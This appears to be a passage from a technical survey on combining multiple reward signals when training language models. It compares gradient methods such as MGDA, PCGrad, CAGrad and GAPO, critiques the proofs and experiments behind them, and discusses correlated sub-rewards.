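ODIN also had the advantage of removing length, which the training loss can measure exactly by counting the tokens in a response. Most dimensions, such as harmlessness, can't be measured so exactly. A developer who wants to remove harmlessness from a helpfulness score must rely on labels or another reward model, and either will introduce errors.

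### Shared neurons in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness inside reward models. They trained 54 single-output models, covering two language model families (GPT-2 and SmolLM2), three sizes per family, three random seeds, and three training sets from HH-RLHF (helpfulness, harmlessness, and both combined).

Mixed models, which were trained on both parts, were usually less accurate on held-out pairs than the specialists. For the smallest SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, the two kinds of specialist averaged 70.5 per cent and the mixed model 64.4. For the largest, with 1.7 billion, the figures were 74.1 and 73.2. This suggests that a larger network can remove much of the interference, but GPT-2 doesn't show this trend, and its largest version had the widest gap.

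Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, the share of test cases solved by at least one specialist that the mixed model also solved. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which they take as evidence that mixed training loses much of what the specialists learned. But if the mixed model's successes were independent of the specialists', retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy, which averaged 0.50 on helpfulness and 0.61 on harmlessness. Low retention therefore shows little more than that these small models did badly on hard tests.

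Some tests give clearer evidence of a loss. On one adversarial set, the harmlessness models were right 74 per cent of the time, the helpfulness models 23 per cent and the mixed models 21 per cent. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model less likely to prefer answers that only look helpful. However, on easy pairs the harmlessness models were right only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the helpfulness models. The harmlessness models may simply have learned to mark down any answer that looks helpful, which would raise their score on the adversarial set.

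To find the neurons behind each behaviour, Tanwar and Atanasova ran each specialist model on its own kind of data and selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation. They then set those neurons to zero. The harmlessness models' accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpfulness models' accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 points on harmlessness tests. They conclude that the neurons for one quality also suppress the other.

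A simpler explanation for the gains is that the scores became noisier, which would improve the accuracy of a model that prefers the wrong answer nearly every time. The harmlessness models' accuracy on innocent questions with alarming words rose from 6 to 33 per cent, while on offensive requests it fell from 99 to 72. Both changes are towards the 50 per cent that guessing would give, as are most of the larger changes in the study. The scores also shrank towards zero, as expected if the neurons carried much of the signal.

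Of the neurons selected for at least one specialist, about 50 per cent were selected for both, compared with 30 per cent for random neurons from the same layers. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Doing the same to neurons in only one specialist's set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the shared group is twice as large as either of the others. Some shared neurons may also be highly active on any text, which the random control doesn't rule out.

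In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the two specialists used the shared neurons in compatible ways. They copied the neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and measured how its accuracy changed. A test scored +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the two specialists' activations usually moved accuracy in opposite directions. The average on helpfulness tests was only −0.04, which is close to no pattern.

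These results make competition for the same neurons plausible in small reward models, but they are less clear evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. HH-RLHF uses different kinds of prompts for the two qualities, so a "harmlessness" neuron might respond to dangerous subjects rather than to harm in the answer. The mixed models also had to combine both qualities into one score. A model with two outputs could weight the same neurons differently for each output, but the study didn't test one.

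### Near-copies and shared errors

Entanglement causes one problem when sub-rewards are nearly identical and another when they share an error.

A multi-gradient method gains almost nothing from sub-rewards that are near-copies of each other. If two rescaled sub-rewards have a correlation of 0.9, their gradients might also have a cosine of about 0.9, which is an angle of 26 degrees, though the exact angle depends on the policy. If the two gradients have equal length, any weighted average of them is within 13 degrees of their plain average, so the choice of weights barely matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning, adds that components which all track correctness will also reach their maximum together, after which none of them can guide training.

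Near-copies also distort a weighted sum. If helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness each get a third of the weight, then helpfulness and correctness, which measure nearly the same quality, get two thirds between them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each reward's weight by one plus the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with the others. Two perfect copies then each get half their original weight, so together they count once. But the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so it also reduces the weight of two rewards that strongly conflict, which are the ones a developer most needs to keep separate.

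Removing the correlation completely can be worse. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, transform the rewards so that they are uncorrelated, then apply the chosen weights. With weights a > b and a correlation of ρ, the second reward's actual weight becomes

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

This weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In one experiment with those weights, the rewards for correct answers and correct format had a correlation of about 0.98. The weights became 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, so training penalised correct formatting, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

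Shared errors are harder to notice because they make the sub-rewards appear to agree. Suppose two sub-rewards measure different qualities but both add a bonus for a confident tone. The gradients of the true qualities are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so no small step improves both, and the bonus has gradient (0, 1). The measured gradients are therefore (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along (0, 1) raises both sub-rewards but only makes the policy sound more confident. Without the shared error, a method that requires every objective to improve would have stopped instead of taking this step. An equally weighted sum also moves along (0, 1), so the multi-gradient method offers no protection in this example.

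Training a separate network for each dimension may not disentangle the dimensions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) concludes that reward models seem to inherit biases from the language model they started from, but its statistical support is weak. The base model that two reward models shared helped predict how similar their scores were, but almost all of that effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for their RewardBench rankings.

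### Checks before training

A developer can start by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and scoring them with every sub-reward model. The developer should then subtract each model's average score for the prompt, so that the correlations between sub-rewards are within prompts, and compare them with the correlations between human labels on the same responses. If the labels correlate at 0.5 and the sub-rewards at 0.8, the reward models probably account for some of the difference, although random errors in the labels also make their correlation look lower than it is.

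There is no obvious cut-off for an acceptable correlation. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward model with five dimensions and says that their correlations, all below 0.47, indicate independence. Two scores with a correlation of 0.47 are not independent, since nearly three quarters of their variance lies along one axis. But if they are normally distributed, they would rank about a third of all pairs in opposite orders, which is enough disagreement for a multi-gradient method to use.

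Pairs on which human labels conflict are especially useful. If people found one response more helpful and the other less harmful, the two sub-reward models should give their higher scores to different responses. If both score the more helpful one higher, the harmlessness model isn't measuring harmlessness, however accurate it is on other pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF contains such pairs for risky prompts, but a developer would need to collect more for ordinary ones.

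Sub-reward models can share an error even when their scores have low correlations and their accuracy is good. To check, a developer can edit responses in ways that shouldn't affect the scores, such as adding padding or removing an expression of doubt that makes no difference to the answer. If the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores all rise after the same edit, the models share an error.

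All of these checks use responses that exist before training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward. They recommend first testing the reward model on a small scale, by using it to pick the best of many sampled responses or in a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. The developer then checks whether correctness improved and whether length, confidence or sycophancy changed. This test can only detect changes in features that the developer measures.

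## How MGDA finds a direction that improves every objective

With several sub-reward models, each training step can compute one gradient per objective, but training needs a rule to combine these gradients into a single update. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) showed how to construct a direction that improves every objective at once, and proved that repeated steps in such directions lead to a Pareto stationary point. Papers on MGDA usually describe losses to minimize. The formulas below use rewards to maximize, so the signs are reversed.

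### Why the shortest vector works

Write gᵢ for the gradient ∇Jᵢ(θ). A small step in the direction d changes objective i at a rate of gᵢ · d. To improve every objective, it makes sense to look for the direction whose worst rate is as high as possible:

maximise, over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1, the smallest of g₁ · d, …, gₘ · d.

This problem has as many unknowns as the policy has parameters, which can be billions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, derive an equivalent problem with only one unknown per objective:

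minimise ‖w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ‖², where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

We call the resulting vector d*. With two gradients, the weighted averages form the line segment between their tips, and d* is the point on that segment closest to the origin. With three, the averages usually fill a triangle.

It isn't obvious that the shortest average should improve everything, but the proof takes only a few lines. Starting from d*, move a small fraction t of the way towards one of the gradients, gᵢ. The result is still a weighted average of the gradients, so it can't be shorter than d*. Its squared length is

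‖d*‖² + 2t d* · (gᵢ − d*) + t²‖gᵢ − d*‖².

When t is very small, the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative. Therefore

gᵢ · d* ≥ ‖d*‖².

This holds for every objective, so if d* isn't zero, a small step along it improves them all. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from Wolfe's criterion, a standard test for whether a point is the closest one to the origin.

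If d* is zero, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. The same weighted average of the rates gᵢ · d is then zero for every direction d, so the rates can't all be positive and the policy is Pareto stationary.

The weighted average of the rates gᵢ · d* is d* · d*, or ‖d*‖². Since no rate is below this average, every objective with a positive weight must improve at exactly that rate. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* describes this property when it says that the rates are often equal by construction. Objectives with zero weight may improve faster.

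No direction of length one can improve every objective at a rate above ‖d*‖, the length of d*. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) therefore recommends using this length to decide when to stop.

This improvement is guaranteed only for small steps. If no objective's gradient changes by more than H times the distance moved, a step of t times d* raises each objective by at least (t − Ht²/2)‖d*‖². This bound is positive when t is below 2/H, but a larger step may overshoot and make an objective worse.

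### Computing the weights

For two objectives, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give a formula for the weight on the first gradient:

w = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖².

If the answer is below 0 or above 1, w becomes 0 or 1. The direction is then wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂.

The earlier example had gradients g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The difference g₂ − g₁ is (−5, 0). Its inner product with g₂ is 5 and its squared length is 25, so w = 5/25 = 0.2. The direction is 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1), the same step that raised both objectives earlier.

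With more than two objectives there is no simple formula, so Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It starts with equal weights and finds the gradient that has the smallest inner product with the current weighted average. It then uses the two-gradient formula to move the average towards that gradient by the amount that makes the average shortest, and repeats. The calculation needs only the gradients' inner products with each other and with themselves, which is ten numbers for four objectives. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that the extra computation with four objectives was negligible compared with the rest of training.

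MGDA also has a problem with random sampling. A policy's gradients are estimated from a batch of responses, and *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning (2023)* points out that plain MGDA computes biased weights from such estimates. Suppose a policy has one parameter and both objectives have a true gradient of 1, so the correct MGDA step is 1. The estimate for the first objective is always 1, but the estimate for the second is either 3 or −1, equally often. The shortest weighted average is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so MGDA's average step is only 0.5. A plain average of the two estimates would be 2 or 0, which averages to the correct step of 1. Larger batches reduce the bias, and several variants of MGDA correct for it.

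### A cheaper version for shared representations

MGDA requires a separate gradient for each objective. Computing each gradient takes a backward pass, which works through the network from output to input to find how each parameter affects that objective, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives. Sener and Koltun's method, MGDA-UB (for "upper bound"), avoids most of this computation.

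It applies to a network with one large shared part and a small output part for each objective. The shared part turns each input into a representation, a list of internal features, and the output parts use only this representation. Write Z for the representations of all the inputs in a batch, and uᵢ for the gradient of objective i with respect to Z. If the matrix A describes how Z changes with the shared parameters, then gᵢ = Aᵀuᵢ, and

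‖w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ‖² ≤ ‖A‖² · ‖w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ‖².

The factor ‖A‖² doesn't depend on the weights, so MGDA-UB ignores it and minimises the other factor. Computing each uᵢ requires a backward pass only through that objective's small output part. Once the weights are known, one backward pass through the shared part gives the step.

With 40 objectives, each for one attribute of a photographed face, this cut training time from 429.9 hours to 16.1. The average error was 8.25 per cent, compared with 8.33 per cent for exact MGDA and 9.62 per cent for an equally weighted sum.

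The bound depends on every objective using the same Z. The face data met this condition because every photograph had all 40 labels. If each objective had its own inputs, u₁ would be zero wherever u₂ was not, so their inner product would always be zero. MGDA-UB would then detect no conflict between objectives, even if their gradients for the shared parameters pointed in opposite directions.

Sub-rewards that score the same responses meet the condition. In a basic policy-gradient method, Z could be the log-probabilities of the sampled responses. Each uᵢ would then be the list of advantages for dimension i, up to a constant, and choosing the weights would need no backward pass.

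Sener and Koltun also claim that if A has full rank (roughly, if the shared parameters can change the representations in any direction), the MGDA-UB step either is zero at a Pareto stationary point or improves every objective. The claim about stationary points is correct, but a nonzero step doesn't always improve every objective. Their proof assumes that if two vectors have a nonnegative inner product, they still do after one of them is multiplied by a positive definite matrix, which is not always true.

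For example, suppose the representation has two features, z₁ = 3θ₁ and z₂ = θ₁ + θ₂, with u₁ = (4, 1) and u₂ = (−1, 1). MGDA-UB chooses weights of 0.2 and 0.8, as before. The gradients with respect to the parameters are (13, 1) and (−2, 1), so the weighted step is (1, 1), which lowers the second objective at a rate of 1. Exact MGDA would choose (0, 1), which raises both objectives. MGDA-UB may still work well in practice, as it did on the faces, but it doesn't guarantee that every objective improves.

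### The direction depends on the split

A reward can be split in many ways. Ordinary training on the weighted sum takes the same step for every split, but MGDA's step depends on the split. Suppose the total reward has gradient (2, 2) and we divide it between two parts in four different ways. Each part's gradient already includes its weight, so the two gradients add up to the total.

In the first split, the gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The formula gives w = 4/8, so the direction is (1, 1), halfway between them, which points the same way as the total gradient.

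The second split has gradients (1, 0) and (1, 2), so w = 4/4 = 1 and the direction is (1, 0). The gradients have a positive inner product, so the parts don't conflict, and a step along the total gradient would raise both. MGDA leaves the second parameter unchanged because changing it doesn't affect the first part, which improves more slowly along the total gradient.

For the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1), w = 4/16 = ¼, and the direction is ¼ × (3, 1) + ¾ × (−1, 1) = (0, 1). Changing the first parameter would help one part and hurt the other, so MGDA keeps it fixed.

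The last split is (4, 4) and (−2, −2). It gives w = 24/72 = ⅓, and the weighted average is ⅓ × (4, 4) + ⅔ × (−2, −2) = (0, 0). Training therefore stops, although a step along (1, 1) would still raise the total.

| Gradients of the two parts | MGDA direction | Rise in the total per unit of step length |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2.83 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (3, 1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
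| (4, 4) and (−2, −2) | None | 0 |

A suitable split can make MGDA follow any direction along which the total reward rises. If the total gradient is G and d is such a direction, the two parts can have gradients d and G − d. The shortest average is then d itself, as long as d is short enough that 2‖d‖² ≤ d · G. The second split in the table is an example, with d = (1, 0). No split can make MGDA follow a direction that lowers the total, because the total is the sum of the parts and MGDA improves each part.

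Dividing a part further can also change the direction. If a developer divides the first part of the first split into two identical halves, each has gradient (1, 0). The shortest weighted average of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) is (0.8, 0.4). The original first part now improves at a rate of 1.6 and the second at 0.8, whereas before they improved equally. This happens because each half has a smaller gradient than the original part. Unlike in a weighted sum, a full-size duplicate would change nothing, because it adds no new weighted averages.

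Adding a dimension can never make d* longer, because the old weighted averages are all still available and a new one replaces the shortest only if it is shorter. With enough dimensions, there may be no direction that improves them all. This can happen with only two dimensions if they are opposites. If a developer rewards both brevity and detail, almost every step that raises one score may lower the other, and MGDA will then stop near the starting policy.

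A developer who uses MGDA should therefore choose only dimensions that matter in their own right and shouldn't get worse. If the second part in the last split is harmlessness, stopping may be the right decision, because the total can rise only by making the model less safe, but if that part is just an arbitrary piece of the score, stopping has no benefit. The developer also needs to choose the units of each score in advance, because plain MGDA doesn't let them set weights to make up for a poor choice, as a weighted sum does.

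### The bias towards small gradients

Since d* is the shortest weighted average, it can't be longer than the shortest gradient. Suppose one objective is far from solved and has a gradient of (10, 0), while another is nearly solved and has a gradient of (0, 0.1). MGDA puts a weight of about 0.9999 on the nearly solved objective, which makes d* about (0.001, 0.1), so almost the whole step follows that objective's gradient.

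Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that depend on two parameters:

L₁ = θ₁² + (θ₂ − 1)²

L₂ = 20 [exp((θ₁² + θ₂² − 1)²) − 1].

Both losses are zero at (0, 1), so the same point minimizes both. L₁ is a bowl centered on that point. L₂ is zero on the circle of radius one and rises steeply on either side. At the starting point (0.8, −0.2), the losses are similar, at about 2.08 and 2.16, but the gradient of L₂ is about eight times as long as that of L₁.

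Plain MGDA stops when it reaches the circle. L₂ is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and putting all the weight on it gives a vector of length zero. Every point on the circle is therefore Pareto stationary, but L₁ is zero at only one of them. At (1, 0), for instance, L₁ is still 2, and moving around the circle would reduce it to zero without raising L₂.

The table shows how many steps each method took to get within 0.01 of the shared minimum.

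| Method | How it weights the gradients | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | MGDA weights, adjusted for each objective's remaining loss | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised | MGDA after scaling every gradient to length one, as in GAPO | 319 |
| GroupDRO | More weight on objectives with higher losses | 823 |
| Uniform | Equal weights | 1,201 |
| Plain MGDA | Shortest weighted average | Stalled |

This is a single run on a problem that Vári-Kakas and colleagues designed to be difficult for methods sensitive to gradient size, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The equally weighted sum was slow but eventually reached a solution, and someone who used plain MGDA to avoid the sum's faults would have done worse.

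Results on real data are mixed. On the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes, Sener and Koltun found that MGDA-UB beat an equally weighted sum on all three of their tasks. Liu and colleagues used a different network on two Cityscapes tasks, and MGDA did worse than equal weights on three of four measures. It did worse still when they trained an image classifier with two auxiliary losses, used only to help the classifier learn from unlabelled images. With 500 labelled images, MGDA reduced accuracy from 67 to 49 per cent. Liu and colleagues say that it neglected the main task, which is predictable when the auxiliary losses must improve too.

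### PCGrad: removing the conflicting part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a rule called PCGrad, for "projecting conflicting gradients". If gᵢ and gⱼ have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.

This removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ and leaves a vector at right angles to gⱼ. PCGrad does this for each gradient, going through the others in random order, then sums the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

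With gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1), PCGrad changes the first to (2.5, 2.5) and the second to about (−0.29, 1.18). Their sum is about (2.21, 3.68), which raises the first objective at a rate of 12.5 and the second at about 1.47. Two conflicting objectives always improve under PCGrad unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. If φ is the angle between the gradients, objective i improves at a rate of ‖gᵢ‖² sin²φ, so the objective with the longer gradient improves faster. MGDA would raise both at the same rate. With three or more objectives, a later PCGrad projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed, so some objectives may get worse.

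Yu and colleagues point out that averaging conflicting gradients should still lead to the best average across objectives. In their account, conflict becomes harmful when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the objectives are sharply curved. A step along the average then follows the longer gradient, improving that objective less than expected and worsening the other more than expected. They prove that under conditions of this kind, a single large enough PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary step would.

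Yu and colleagues prove that, with two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point, both projected gradients are zero and training stops, even if the sum could still improve. They argue that this is unlikely in practice because random sampling keeps the estimated gradients from being exactly opposed.

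### CAGrad: staying close to the average

Liu and colleagues' own method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), begins with the average gradient, g₀, and looks nearby for a direction that does more for the worst-off objective. It solves

maximise the smallest gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

The number c, which the developer chooses, sets how far the step may depart from the average. The solution is

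d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · g_w / ‖g_w‖,

where g_w is the weighted average of the gradients that minimises g_w · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖g_w‖. If c is zero, this is ordinary training on the average. As c becomes very large, the direction approaches MGDA's.

When c is below 1, every permitted direction has a positive inner product with g₀, so the average objective keeps improving until its gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad then converges to a stationary point of the average objective, provided the steps are small enough. Neither MGDA nor PCGrad has this guarantee, and in a two-parameter test, where both ended depended on where they started. Ordinary training got stuck in two of five runs in the same test.

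The four splits of the total gradient (2, 2) show how the rules differ. CAGrad uses c = 0.5 here. Step lengths are not comparable between columns.

| Gradients of the two parts | MGDA | PCGrad | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.71, 1) |
| (3, 1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.6, 3.2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (4, 4) and (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

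PCGrad follows the total gradient when the parts don't conflict, so it is less sensitive to the split than MGDA. Like MGDA, though, it stops in the case shown in the last row. CAGrad continues in that case, which lowers the second part. It gives priority to the average and protects the worst-off objective only as far as c allows. Liu and colleagues note that g₀ can be the gradient of any main objective, so a developer who has already chosen weights could use the gradient of the weighted sum.

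On ten simulated robot tasks, a single policy succeeded 49 per cent of the time with ordinary training, 72 per cent with PCGrad and 83 per cent with CAGrad. Separate policies for each task succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Each task had its own reward, so the gains may not carry over to sub-rewards that conflict on the same response.

The guarantees for all three methods also assume that training moves the parameters along the computed direction. But developers usually pass that direction to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's change according to the size of its recent gradients. With gradients (4, 2) and (−8, 6), MGDA's direction is (1, 3), which raises both objectives at a rate of 10. Adam's first step changes both parameters by about the same amount, so it moves them along (1, 1), which lowers the second objective.

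## Multi-gradient methods adapted to language models

When all the sub-reward models share a domain, the policy generates each response once and every sub-reward model scores it. Training on m separate tasks requires responses to m sets of prompts. Generating text is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning for language models, so sharing responses can save a lot of time.

The objectives can also share the forward pass, in which the policy computes the log-probability of each token, but each objective needs its own backward pass because it weights those log-probabilities by its own advantages. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an update takes about as much computation as 3 forward passes with one objective and 9 with four.

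Storing a separate gradient for each objective also takes memory. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model fills 14 gigabytes, and ten fill 140. MGDA has to keep all the gradients until it has chosen the weights, because the weights depend on the inner products between the gradients. With two objectives the increase is moderate, because ordinary training with Adam already stores about four numbers per parameter (the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages) and each further objective adds one. PAMA avoids storing separate gradients by choosing its weights from the rewards instead.

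### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

Plain MGDA follows the objective with the smallest gradient, which is often the one that needs the least work. GAPO, the method that Li and colleagues developed, rescales the gradients before choosing the weights. It replaces each gᵢ with

gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ,

finds the shortest weighted average of these rescaled gradients, and takes a step along it. With p = 1, every gradient has length one. With p = 2, a gradient of length 10 becomes one of length 0.1, so the longest gradients become the shortest.

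The step still improves every objective, because rescaling a gradient doesn't change its direction. Only the rates of improvement change. MGDA's direction has the same inner product with every rescaled gradient that gets a positive weight, so the corresponding objectives improve at rates proportional to ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ. The table shows this for the gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1).

| Rule | Direction | First objective's rate divided by the second's |
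|---|---|---|
| Plain MGDA | (0, 1) | 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.13, 0.47) | 2.9 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.09, 0.15) | 8.5 |

Li and colleagues argue that a long gradient means the objective can still improve a lot. But the length may also just reflect the objective's units, since doubling an objective doubles its gradient. With p = 1, every gradient has length one, so the units don't matter, which is an advantage over both plain MGDA and a weighted sum of rewards.

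With only two objectives, both versions of GAPO simplify. If p = 1, the weighted averages of the two normalized gradients form a line segment whose endpoints are both at distance one from the origin, so the closest point to the origin is always the midpoint. The weights are therefore one half each, whatever the angle between the gradients, and there is no need to run MGDA to find them.

If p = 2 and the gradients conflict, GAPO's direction is the same as PCGrad's. Both are proportional to

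g₁ + g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

In the example above, PCGrad's step was about (2.21, 3.68), 25 times GAPO's. All the experiments in the GAPO paper have two objectives, so they test an average of normalised gradients and a method similar to PCGrad. They can't show how well the search for the shortest average works with more than two objectives.

It is unclear whether the experiments used these rules. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, but the update formula in the appendix applies them to the original losses. For p = 1, the appendix formula would be ordinary training on an equally weighted sum. For p = 2, the weights in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, so the step would be 0.8 × (4, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 1) = (3, 1), which makes the second objective worse. The formula may leave out the rescaling by mistake. The same appendix gives the penalty for drifting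 from the starting model opposite signs in the two rewards, which is presumably also a misprint.

### Using only the last layer

To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the weights from the gradients of the policy's last layer. This can also save computation, because a backward pass starts at the last layer and can stop there for each objective. A single full backward pass through the weighted losses then gives the update.

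*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the standard definitions of MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad, which use the gradient of the full model. MGDA's guarantee depends on using the full gradient. GAPO uses only the last layer's gradient, so it can miss conflicts elsewhere in the network. Suppose the last layer has two parameters, the rest of the network has one, and the full gradients of two objectives are (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, −2). Their last-layer parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have equal lengths and are at right angles, so GAPO detects no conflict and gives each a weight of one half. The full step is then (0.5, 0.5, 1), which lowers the second objective at a rate of 1.5 because the gradients conflict only in the third parameter, outside the last layer.

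For two objectives and p = 1, GAPO needs only the lengths of the gradients, so using just the last layer does limited damage. If the last layer makes up the same share of both gradients' lengths, dividing by the last-layer lengths gives the same direction as dividing by the full lengths, and the guarantee still holds. In the example, the shares were 24 and 45 per cent, a large enough difference to break the guarantee.

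### GAPO's results on Mistral-7B

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the helpfulness and cost models from Safe RLHF as sub-reward models. They reversed the sign of the cost so that a higher score means more harmless. They scored the policies on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on HH-RLHF, which they hadn't used for training. Fast RL, in the table below, adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training.

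| Policy | Helpful, PKU | Harmless, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| PPO for helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| PPO for harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
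| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate plain MGDA, Fast RL and Safe RLHF on both sets of prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the cost model classed 83.8 per cent of responses as harmless under GAPO with p = 1, compared with 79.6 per cent under plain MGDA. On HH-RLHF, the shares were 89.5 and 84.0 per cent. So rescaling the gradients seems to help, at least by these measures.

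The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative than it appears, because Safe RLHF only limits the average cost and the starting model already met the limit of zero used here. As Li and colleagues suspect, the weight on harmlessness probably fell quickly and training then concentrated on helpfulness. A stricter limit would have made the comparison fairer.

A more important omission from the table is PPO on a fixed, equally weighted sum of the two rewards, the simplest alternative. Without it, readers can't tell how much of GAPO's lead over the specialists comes from normalising the gradients and how much from training on both rewards.

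The scores also come from the same two reward models that trained the policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit their mistakes would score well. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o compare each policy with the starting model, on 129 general questions for helpfulness and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with p = 1 again beat Safe RLHF. It also did much better than GAPO with p = 2, although their average reward-model scores on HH-RLHF were nearly equal (11.19 and 11.23). This disagreement is a reason not to give much weight to small differences in the table.

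### User weights in P-GAPO

GAPO has no setting for a user's priorities. A second version, P-GAPO, adds one by giving up the search for the shortest average. Its step is

λ₁g₁/‖g₁‖ + … + λₘgₘ/‖gₘ‖,

where the user fixes the weights λ in advance. This is a fixed weighted sum of normalised gradients, and it no longer guarantees that every objective improves. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the second objective gets worse whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25, or an angle of about 104 degrees.

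P-GAPO's weights also don't produce the compromise a user might expect. Take a policy with one parameter and the objectives J₁ = −(θ − 1)² and J₂ = −(θ + 1)², whose best points are 1 and −1. Between those points, the normalised gradients are +1 and −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the step is always +0.6, so the policy moves all the way to θ = 1, the best point for the first objective alone. Ordinary training on the weighted sum would stop at θ = 0.6. With equal weights, P-GAPO stops at whichever point between −1 and 1 it reaches first.

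The same problem arises with any number of parameters. At a Pareto stationary point with two objectives, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless one of them is zero. If they are normalised and given unequal weights, they can't cancel, so training continues towards the objective with the larger weight. Real training has noisy gradients and stops after a set number of steps, which is probably why the weights had a more gradual effect in the experiments.

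Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and compared it with PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards. P-GAPO was mostly better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both beat rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of the two single-objective policies. A weight of 0.4 on a normalised gradient isn't equivalent to a weight of 0.4 on a reward, so it makes more sense to compare the Pareto fronts of P-GAPO and PPO than to compare their policies weight by weight. P-GAPO's front is somewhat better in the middle.

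### MGDA-Decoupled: dividing by the loss

Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that normalising treats a nearly solved objective and a barely started one as equally urgent. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, uses a separate DPO loss Lᵢ for each dimension. The method chooses nonnegative weights that add up to one and minimise

‖c₁∇L₁/L₁ + … + cₘ∇Lₘ/Lₘ‖.

It then applies these weights to the original gradients and steps along −(c₁∇L₁ + … + cₘ∇Lₘ), with a minus sign because the Lᵢ are losses to be minimized.

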